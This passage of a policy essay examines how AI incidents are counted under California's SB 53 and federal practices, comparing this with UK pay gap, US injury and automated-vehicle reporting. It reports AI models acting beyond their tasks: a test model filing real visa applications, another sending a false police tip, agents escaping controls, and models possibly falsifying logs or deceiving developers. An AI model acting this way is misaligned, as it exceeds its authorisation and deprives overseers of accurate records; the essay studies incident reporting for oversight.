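In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had applied for American visas. Hoefer recounts that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

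Another of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months. OpenAI also gave notice late in a case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

On the facts Hoefer gives, neither of Anthropic's cases would enter California's total, because his account mentions no injury, no large loss and no attempt by a model to deceive Anthropic about its controls. Voluntary disclosure can therefore supplement the official figure. In this case, the public learned that a model under test could mistake a real government service for a practice one, although no state law required anyone to disclose it.

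It is less clear how to count these cases. The visa applications could count as one incident with one cause, two incidents in different months, or 20 separate submissions. The police tip could be counted in July, when the model sent it, in September, when Anthropic noticed, or in October, when the police found out. Counting by date of disclosure would make it look as if Anthropic's models behaved badly in October, although the events the company described then took place from May to August. A long delay in disclosure can move an event into a different year.

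### The White House demand and the federal practices

After Anthropic's disclosure about the visas, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents with their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents.

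Neither the task force's demand nor the agencies' practices bind a private company on their own. The agencies describe their practices as voluntary. The task force said "must", but a White House body cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. A legal duty needs a statute, a regulation or a contract, and Hoefer's account mentions none. CNA had found in September that there was no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior. NPR notes that the accord major AI companies signed at the White House that month is also nonbinding.

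The practices could still acquire legal force through SB 53, but only if a company first commits to following them. A large developer's published framework must describe how it incorporates national standards. If a company stated in its framework that it would follow the federal practices and report every qualifying event to the agencies, the state could fine it for failing to do so. The Office of Emergency Services can also accept federal guidance, not just federal law, as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the guidance meets the Act's conditions. A developer that chose to follow such guidance and then failed to meet its standards would violate SB 53.

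The federal definitions are much broader than California's. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has set up. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an attacker's instructions, such as text hidden on a web page. The practices also define a "control near miss" as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both with the three agencies.

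Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. A national count using this definition would overlap with California's, but neither could replace the other. The national count would include many events that California leaves out and miss some that California includes. For example, if spies stole a model's weights and someone was injured as a result, the developer would have to report it to California, even though no agent had acted without instructions.

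Under the practices, companies would preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause. In the formula, these steps would raise the share of events that companies detect. A company that follows them will probably find more incidents than one that does not, so its voluntary disclosures could make it look less safe.

### Whether volunteered reports can fill the gap

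Suppose that in the earlier example, a year with 250 events and an official total of 6, companies also publish accounts of 44 events on their websites. Four of these meet the legal definition and 40 do not. Adding the two figures gives 50, but three of the published events are already in the official total, so there are 47 distinct events. Completeness rises from 2.4 percent (6 of 250) to 18.8 percent (47 of 250).

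That would be a large improvement, but companies choose which events make up the 44. Suppose one developer has 20 events and publishes 16, while another has 60 and publishes 6. In the public record, the first appears to have had almost three times as many events as the second, when it actually had a third as many. Nobody outside the companies can correct the comparison without knowing how many events each one left out.

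The California lawsuit gives some idea of how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. OpenAI had already been publishing incidents voluntarily, but the state's investigation found more than 80. According to NPR, that was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found on their own. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta said the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of the other incidents.

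Companies have reasons to hold back, because disclosure can bring criticism and legal trouble. The Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic after it came forward, and California's complaint against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures. A company lawyer who read the complaint might well advise publishing less next time. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling the investigation, so withholding information can bring legal trouble too.

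Publishing an incident costs a company money immediately, while hiding one does so only if someone finds out. Suppose that publishing would cost $10 million in lost business and legal trouble, and that being caught hiding the incident would cost $50 million. On money alone, the company should publish only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. If an agent breaks into another firm's computers, that firm may complain. Outsiders are much less likely to notice if an agent escapes its limits but stays within the developer's own network. The voluntary record is therefore probably weakest on incidents inside companies, which the official total also tends to miss.

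Some companies may publish voluntarily because their staff believe other developers need the warning, or because a reputation for honesty can matter to customers. But they can't make their rivals do the same. A legal duty requires every covered developer to report, and an anonymized total does not identify those that report the most.

### Estimating what both lists missed

When two incomplete lists cover the same events, their overlap can show roughly how many events both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a quarter do, the first catch probably took about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

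The formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose that one list has 40 events, the other has 30, and 12 are on both. The second list caught 12 of the 40 events on the first, or 30 percent. If it caught 30 percent of all events too, its 30 entries represent a total of 100:

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

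The lists contain 58 distinct events between them, so about 42 are missing from both.

The estimate works only if being on one list does not affect an event's chance of being on the other. Safety disclosures are unlikely to meet that condition. Candid companies tend to both report to the state and publish, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the true total is 100 but candor raises the overlap from 12 to 24, the formula gives 50. If companies publish mainly what they did not have to report, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

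Matching errors also have a large effect. If officials fail to match four of the 12 shared events, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. Outsiders could not do the matching because California's report will be anonymous, but the Office of Emergency Services could, since it knows which company filed each report.

The method also cannot find events that had no chance of appearing on either list. In the year with 250 events, the official list has 6 and the published list has 4 events that meet the legal definition, with 3 on both. The formula gives 6 × 4 / 3 = 8, which is the number of in-scope events that developers detected. It misses the two in-scope events that developers never noticed and so could not report or publish. It also misses the 240 events outside the definition, which could never have been on the official list.

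Using all 44 published events in the formula would not recover those. It would give 6 × 44 / 3 = 88, which matches no quantity in the example. The published list would include events that the official list could not contain, so the overlap would no longer show what share of all events either list included.

A second list from someone other than the developers would be more useful. Outside researchers and hacked companies can notice an escape that the developer missed, and their discoveries depend less on the developer's candor. Their list would still leave out events that never touched an outsider's systems. With counts as small as 6 and 4, one more match between the lists lowers the estimated total from 8 to 6, so officials should publish a range rather than a single number.

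### Publishing the two together

The official total and the voluntary record are more useful side by side, as long as they are kept separate. The table continues the invented example into a second year, when legislators widen the definition to cover 40 percent of events. The number of events and the shares that developers detect and report stay the same. The table also adds a few voluntary reports on smaller models. The companies have not published these reports.

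| Line in the annual report | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports that meet the original definition | 6 | 6 |
| Required reports that meet only the wider definition | Not collected | 54 |
| Voluntary reports on models below the compute threshold | 3 | 2 |
| Events that companies published themselves | 44 | 40 |
| Published events that are also in the lines above | 3 | 30 |
| Distinct known events | 50 | 72 |

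The number of required reports, given alone, would show a rise from 6 to 60, although the first line shows no change under the original definition. The last line excludes duplicates, but its increase also comes from the new definition, so the state should never quote it alone.

Four rules would produce a table like this.

1. Keep separate totals for what the law required, what companies reported voluntarily to the state and what they only published. A fall in volunteering would then not look like an improvement in safety.
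2. State the definition beside each total, along with the number of developers covered and whether the year refers to when an event happened, when the company discovered it or when the office reviewed it. The state should also say how many reports it rejected as outside the definition.
3. Reconcile the lists before publication. A developer could state in its report whether it has described the event publicly, and the office could then count the overlap without naming anyone.
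4. Continue the old series after a change in the definition. Officials cannot apply a wider definition to earlier years, because nobody filed those events, but they can mark which new reports would have met the old one. A few years of both figures would let readers see the trend across the change.

SB 53 seems to leave the Office of Emergency Services free to do most of this now, because it sets a minimum for the annual report's contents and prohibits only certain sensitive details. However, the office could not make developers confirm that they had no incidents to report, and would probably need legislation to do so. Such statements would help explain a total of zero, because a company that had to sign one would have to check its records first and could face consequences if it was false. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will have to ensure that government gets enough information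 about serious incidents, and a signed statement that there were none is part of that information.

The main objection to a more detailed table is that it could expose companies. There are few large frontier developers, so a line with a single incident might be easy to trace. The office could combine the smallest categories or give a range such as "one to four". The state has less to protect when the company has already published the event. If the developer agrees, the state could confirm that the total includes that event, which would give readers at least one case to check how the state applies its definition.

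## What excluded groups did to official figures in other fields

Official figures in other fields have also left out groups that mattered to the result, and people in some of those fields have dealt with the consequences for years. British pay statistics omit the owners of professional firms, American injury records often don't link contract workers' injuries to the sites where they happen, and California's reports on automated vehicles left out much of the driving.

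### Partners and the UK gender pay gap

British employers with at least 250 employees must publish the gap between men's and women's pay every year. The UK Government's *The Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations 2017* (2017) express the mean gap as a percentage of men's pay:

gap = (A − B) / A × 100

A is men's mean hourly pay and B is women's. If men average £25 an hour and women £20, the gap is 20 percent.

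The UK's gender pay gap calculation leaves out partners. The UK Government's *Who needs to report* explains that partners take a share of the profits, which is not comparable with employees' pay. That is a fair technical point, but partners are usually the best-paid people at an accounting or law firm, and most are men.

The four largest accounting firms initially left their equity partners, who own the firms, out of their figures. In March 2018 they published voluntary figures that included them. Personnel Today compared the two sets, although the regulations require a separate figure for each legal entity and the voluntary figures cover whole firms.

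| Legal entity | Mean gap, employees | Mean gap, whole firm with partners | Median gap, employees | Median gap, whole firm with partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY Services Ltd | 19.7% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| KPMG UK Ltd | 22.3% | 42% | 22.1% | 27% |
| PwC LLP | 33.1% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| PwC Services Ltd | 12% | 43.8% | 13.1% | 18.7% |
| Deloitte LLP | 17% | 43.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| Deloitte MCS Ltd | 20.4% | 43.2% | 17.8% | 15.2% |

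The mean gap is higher in every row when partners are included. The median appears to fall at PwC LLP and Deloitte MCS, but those rows compare one part of a firm with the whole firm.

Deloitte (2018) reported a mean gender pay gap of 18.2 percent among its employees, 13.8 percent among its equity partners, and 43.2 percent for the two groups combined. The combined gap was larger because men held most of the partnerships, so including partners raised men's average pay much more than women's.

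KPMG (2026) reports that in April 2025 the firm had 15,805 people excluding its equity partners and 16,207 including them. The 402 partners, 298 men and 104 women, made up 2.5 percent of the firm, but including them raised the mean gender pay gap from 17.1 percent to 30.2 percent.

Suppose the average male employee earns 100 units, so that the average female employee earns 82.9, and every equity partner of either sex earns 1,000:

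men: (7,889 × 100 + 298 × 1,000) / 8,187 = 132.8

women: (7,916 × 82.9 + 104 × 1,000) / 8,020 = 94.8

gap: (132.8 − 94.8) / 132.8 = 28.6 percent

In this example, which uses an invented figure of 1,000, the gap rises by 11.5 points even though male and female partners earn the same. KPMG's comparison also switches from hourly pay to total earnings, so the partners may not account for all of its 13-point rise.

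### The pressure to include partners

Nicky Morgan, then chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that firms were following the letter of the law but not its spirit, according to The Independent's *Some UK businesses accused of understating gender pay gap*. Leaders in London's financial district also argued that the figures were misleading, the Law Gazette reported. Bloomberg's *Deloitte, PwC and EY Cave to Pressure on U.K. Gender Pay Gap* (2018) reports that the three accounting firms then agreed to revise their numbers.

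The House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Gender pay gap reporting* (2018) includes PwC's explanation for not publishing partners' pay at first. Laura Hinton, PwC's chief people officer, said the regulations had not required it, and that the firm decided to publish once people began to accuse companies of hiding the figures. In hindsight, she thought PwC should have published them from the start. The committee noted that 81 percent of PwC's partners were men and suspected that this had influenced the original decision.

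Most of the major law firms took longer to release figures that included partners. Slaughter and May told the committee that its diversity statistics already showed the imbalance and that it needed clearer guidance on the calculation. The committee then wrote to six leading firms. Five sent figures, and the sixth, Allen & Overy, promised to publish its own that September. Slaughter and May's median pay gap was 38.5 percent without partners, according to the Law Gazette, and 41.6 percent with them. At Thorntons, the only firm in Scotland to publish both figures, the gap rose from 37.2 to 55.2 percent when partners were included, the Law Society of Scotland reported.

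Parliamentary pressure did not change the law. The Treasury Committee called the omission of partners' pay "outrageous", according to the Law Gazette, and the business committee recommended guidance on including it. The government declined to require its inclusion, according to Pinsent Masons' *No plans to extend UK gender pay gap reporting requirements*. The December 2025 guidance still tells employers to leave partners out. The next planned reform would make action plans compulsory from spring 2027 if Parliament legislates, according to the UK Government's *Gender pay gap reporting and creating an action plan* (2026).

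### Whether the voluntary figures were comparable

The accounting firms continued to publish figures that included partners, which partly made up for their omission from the official ones. But each firm had to choose its own method. PwC based its partner figure on total distributable profits rather than full-time pay, according to International Accounting Bulletin, while Deloitte combined employees' salaries and bonuses with partners' total earnings. The business committee also found that law firms could not be compared accurately because their methods differed.

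The Law Gazette reported that PwC's mean gender pay gap rose from 13.7 to 43.8 percent when it included partners, but the business committee gave the rise as 12 to 33 percent. Personnel Today lists 12 and 33.1 percent as the employee figures for two different PwC companies, so the committee probably mistook one of them for the figure with partners. If so, its report understated the effect of the exclusion it was criticizing.

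The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, tried to standardize how firms include partners in their pay gap figures. It recommended using a full year's total compensation and assuming that partners work the same weekly hours as employees, according to The Global Legal Post's *Transparency call over pay gaps*. But The Law Society's *Gender pay gap reporting* lets each firm decide whether to follow these recommendations. The Law Society analyzed 42 law firms' figures for 2020 and found that most firms still did not include partners' pay.

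Firms also choose which average to emphasize. PwC (2026) announced a median gap of 4.7 percent for staff and partners together. A few hundred very high earners affect a mean much more than a median, so this figure is not directly comparable with KPMG's mean of 30.2 percent. In Deloitte's *Pay & Inclusion Report 2025* (2025), the gap including partners is 27.5 percent by the mean and 10.8 percent by the median.

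Comparing a firm with its own past is safer. Deloitte's mean gap was 18.2 percent without equity partners in its 2017 report and 43.2 percent with them in 2018. The next year's figures were 18.1 and 41.1 percent, according to Consulting Point, and by April 2025 they were 11.9 and 27.5 percent. Both measures fell by roughly 35 percent over the whole period. At this firm, the figure without equity partners greatly understated the gap but showed the trend fairly well.

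Even that comparison is imperfect, because Deloitte's original employee figure included its salaried partners, about a third of all its partners. The UK Government's *Preparing your data* now tells employers to exclude salaried partners from the calculation.

### Contractors in the pay figures

The pay regulations treat contractors differently from partners. An employer must include a self-employed person who has to do the work personally, unless it lacks the pay data and could not reasonably obtain them. The guidance suggests asking the contractor for the data. Agency workers count toward the agency's figures, and people who work for a service company count toward that company's.

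An employer can therefore change its reported pay gap without changing anyone's pay. If a bank transfers its low-paid and mostly female cleaning staff to an outside company, the bank's gap will probably shrink. The cleaners will appear in the outside company's figures only if that company is large enough to report. A UK Government impact assessment describes planned regulations that would link contractors and providers of outsourced services in pay gap reporting.

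The incomplete figures still seem to have influenced employers. The assessment cites two academic studies that estimated the regulations had narrowed the pay gap among employees at covered organizations by 14 and 19 percent, respectively.

### Contract workers in US injury records

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many American employers to keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid. Under section 1904.31 of its regulations, an employer records injuries to everyone on its payroll and to anyone else whose work it supervises day to day. A warehouse therefore logs an injury to a temporary worker who takes instructions from its own manager, while an injury to an electrician working there under a contractor's supervisor goes in the contractor's log.

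OSHA expects the two companies to coordinate so that each injury appears only once. The rule does not cover self-employed people or partners.

Contracting out dangerous work can make a site look safer. Suppose a refinery employs 600 people and 18 are injured in a year, a rate of 3 per 100. Eight of the injured belong to a maintenance crew of 100. If the refinery replaces that crew with a contractor that supervises its own workers, and the same injuries occur, the refinery will record 10 injuries among 500 people, or 2 per 100, and the contractor will record 8 per 100. The refinery's rate falls by a third, although the national total does not change.

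In 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to identify contractors in its annual census of fatal work injuries. It defined them as people employed by one firm who died while doing a job for another firm that was responsible for the site. The census counted 829 such deaths in 2015, or 17 percent of the 4,836 fatal work injuries that year. The standard industry tables assign each death to the employer's industry, so a contractor's death at a refinery may appear under construction. The total includes all 829 deaths, but a reader looking up how dangerous refineries are could easily miss some of them. The census excludes nonfatal injuries, which are far more common, so it does not measure this effect for them.

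The recording rule may also discourage companies from supervising contract workers. James Rebitzer (1995) argued in *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* that companies avoided such supervision partly because it could make them legally liable, and that this harmed safety. The rule gives them another reason to avoid it, because a site that takes over supervision must also record the workers' injuries on its own log.

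OSHA closed part of the gap with a 1992 standard that requires operators of plants handling highly hazardous chemicals to keep a log of contract workers' injuries from work in the hazardous areas. Some large oil companies, including Shell and BP, also publish injury rates that cover employees and contractors. At most other sites, a contractor that supervises its own workers still keeps the only required record of their injuries.

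### Automated vehicles in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurred when the automated system failed and handed over control, or when safety required the test driver to take over.

The reports covered only testing in California. They left out driving in other states, on private tracks and in simulation, as well as commercial trips under a separate deployment permit. They also generally left out driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, because a human remains responsible for driving. When a company moved its vehicles from testing into commercial service, their miles dropped out of the reports. This could raise or lower the company's published rate. The rate would look worse if the remaining tests took place on harder roads, but failures during paid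 trips would not appear at all.

Companies also had to judge which interventions were needed for safety. One company might tell its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, while another might let the vehicle try to recover. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement for about every 206 miles in 2018. The next year it reported six in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. That put it ahead of Waymo, which reported one every 13,219 miles, though Waymo had driven about 13 times as far. Baidu's almost 90-fold improvement in a year probably came more from easier routes or a change in what it counted than from safer vehicles.

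Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the automated-vehicle company Cruise, criticized the measure in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020). In April 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of failures that affect a vehicle's ability to drive. It also proposed requiring data on hard braking and on vehicles that become stuck.

### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports from companies nationwide since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A crash can be reportable if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting by showing that the system switched off just before the collision. The order covers commercial trips and driver-assistance systems as well as testing. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, narrowed the order.

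| Rule | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting the more serious crashes | 1 day | 5 days |
| Crash with driver assistance on, where a vehicle needs towing but no other trigger applies | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash involving an automated driving system | Reportable with any property damage | Reportable above $1,000 in property damage |

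These rules could reduce the number of reports even if vehicles crashed just as often. Publishing a separate count of the crashes that meet the newer thresholds in each year would make the earlier figures comparable, since the older reports covered a broader range of crashes.

The federal order does not require companies to report how far all their vehicles drove, so the counts alone cannot show which company is safer. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has five times as many crashes as one with 10 in 1 million miles, but a tenth of the crash rate.

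Waymo voluntarily publishes the miles its driverless vehicles have covered, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. It also publishes a list of crashes that readers can match to its federal reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, a 2024 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, used mileage and crash data to compare the company's vehicles with human drivers. It found that Waymo's vehicles had about 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury per mile. Outsiders can check the crash list against the federal reports, but Waymo still supplies the mileage and helped to choose the comparison.

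Required reports can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The crash still counted in the federal total, so the omission would not have shown up there.

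### Where the comparison with AI incidents holds

These cases show that the size of an excluded group is a poor guide to its effect on a figure. Equity partners were 2.5 percent of KPMG, but the firm's mean pay gap rose 13 points when it included them. Models that only a developer's own staff use could affect a count of AI incidents just as much, and they may not misbehave at the same rate as released models.

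Companies can also move work outside a definition by outsourcing it. A refinery can hire a maintenance contractor, and an AI developer can send a dangerous test to an outside evaluator. Less information is lost in the refinery's case, because the contractor usually has to keep its own injury log. An outside evaluator has no such duty, so the state may never learn of an incident in its tests.

The British case suggests that public pressure works when the request is specific. Members of Parliament knew which people were missing from the figures and could ask six named law firms for one number. California's legislators could put a similar question to AI developers, such as how many times a model connected to the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline. Companies could more easily evade a general request for every safety incident, because each could decide what counted.

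### Where it fails

Payrolls and crashes are much easier to count than misbehavior by AI models. A firm knows who its partners are and what it paid them, so it can calculate the missing figure in a few days once it decides to publish. A developer may not know how often its models escaped their controls. Anthropic found its models' attacks on real organizations only when it searched old test transcripts, and a model can falsify the records such a search relies on.

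NHTSA has estimated that police receive no report of about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of crashes that injure someone, even though a crash usually leaves damage and often another driver, an insurer or a police officer knows about it. The unreported share could well be larger for AI agents that escape their limits inside a developer's own network, but there is no independent count of such events to estimate it from.

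People can also agree more easily that a crash happened than that a model deceived its developer. Two engineers might read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model hid a failure or misunderstood its instructions. Payroll data involve some judgment too and can be wrong. KPMG had to restate its April 2025 figures after finding an error in the underlying data, but it could correct them from records it already held. When engineers disagree about what a model was doing, there may be no further record to settle the question.

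AI incidents also have no standard equivalent of miles driven. A developer could divide its incidents by test runs, hours of operation or actions taken, but one agent's run may last a minute and another's a week. If a company splits each long run into ten short ones, its incident rate per run falls by 90 percent with no change in the models. Even a complete list of incidents would not allow a fair comparison between developers until they agreed on a unit.

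Including an excluded group can raise or lower an average such as the pay gap, but including missed AI incidents can only raise the incident count. If officials remove duplicates and false reports, the true number of incidents is at least as high as their count.

A minimum may not show the trend, though. Deloitte's two pay measures fell at about the same pace, plausibly because the same effort to promote women affected both. AI incidents that kill people and those that harm nobody might not rise and fall together. Better emergency controls could prevent deaths even as models escaped more often, and a state that counted only deaths would then report an improvement.
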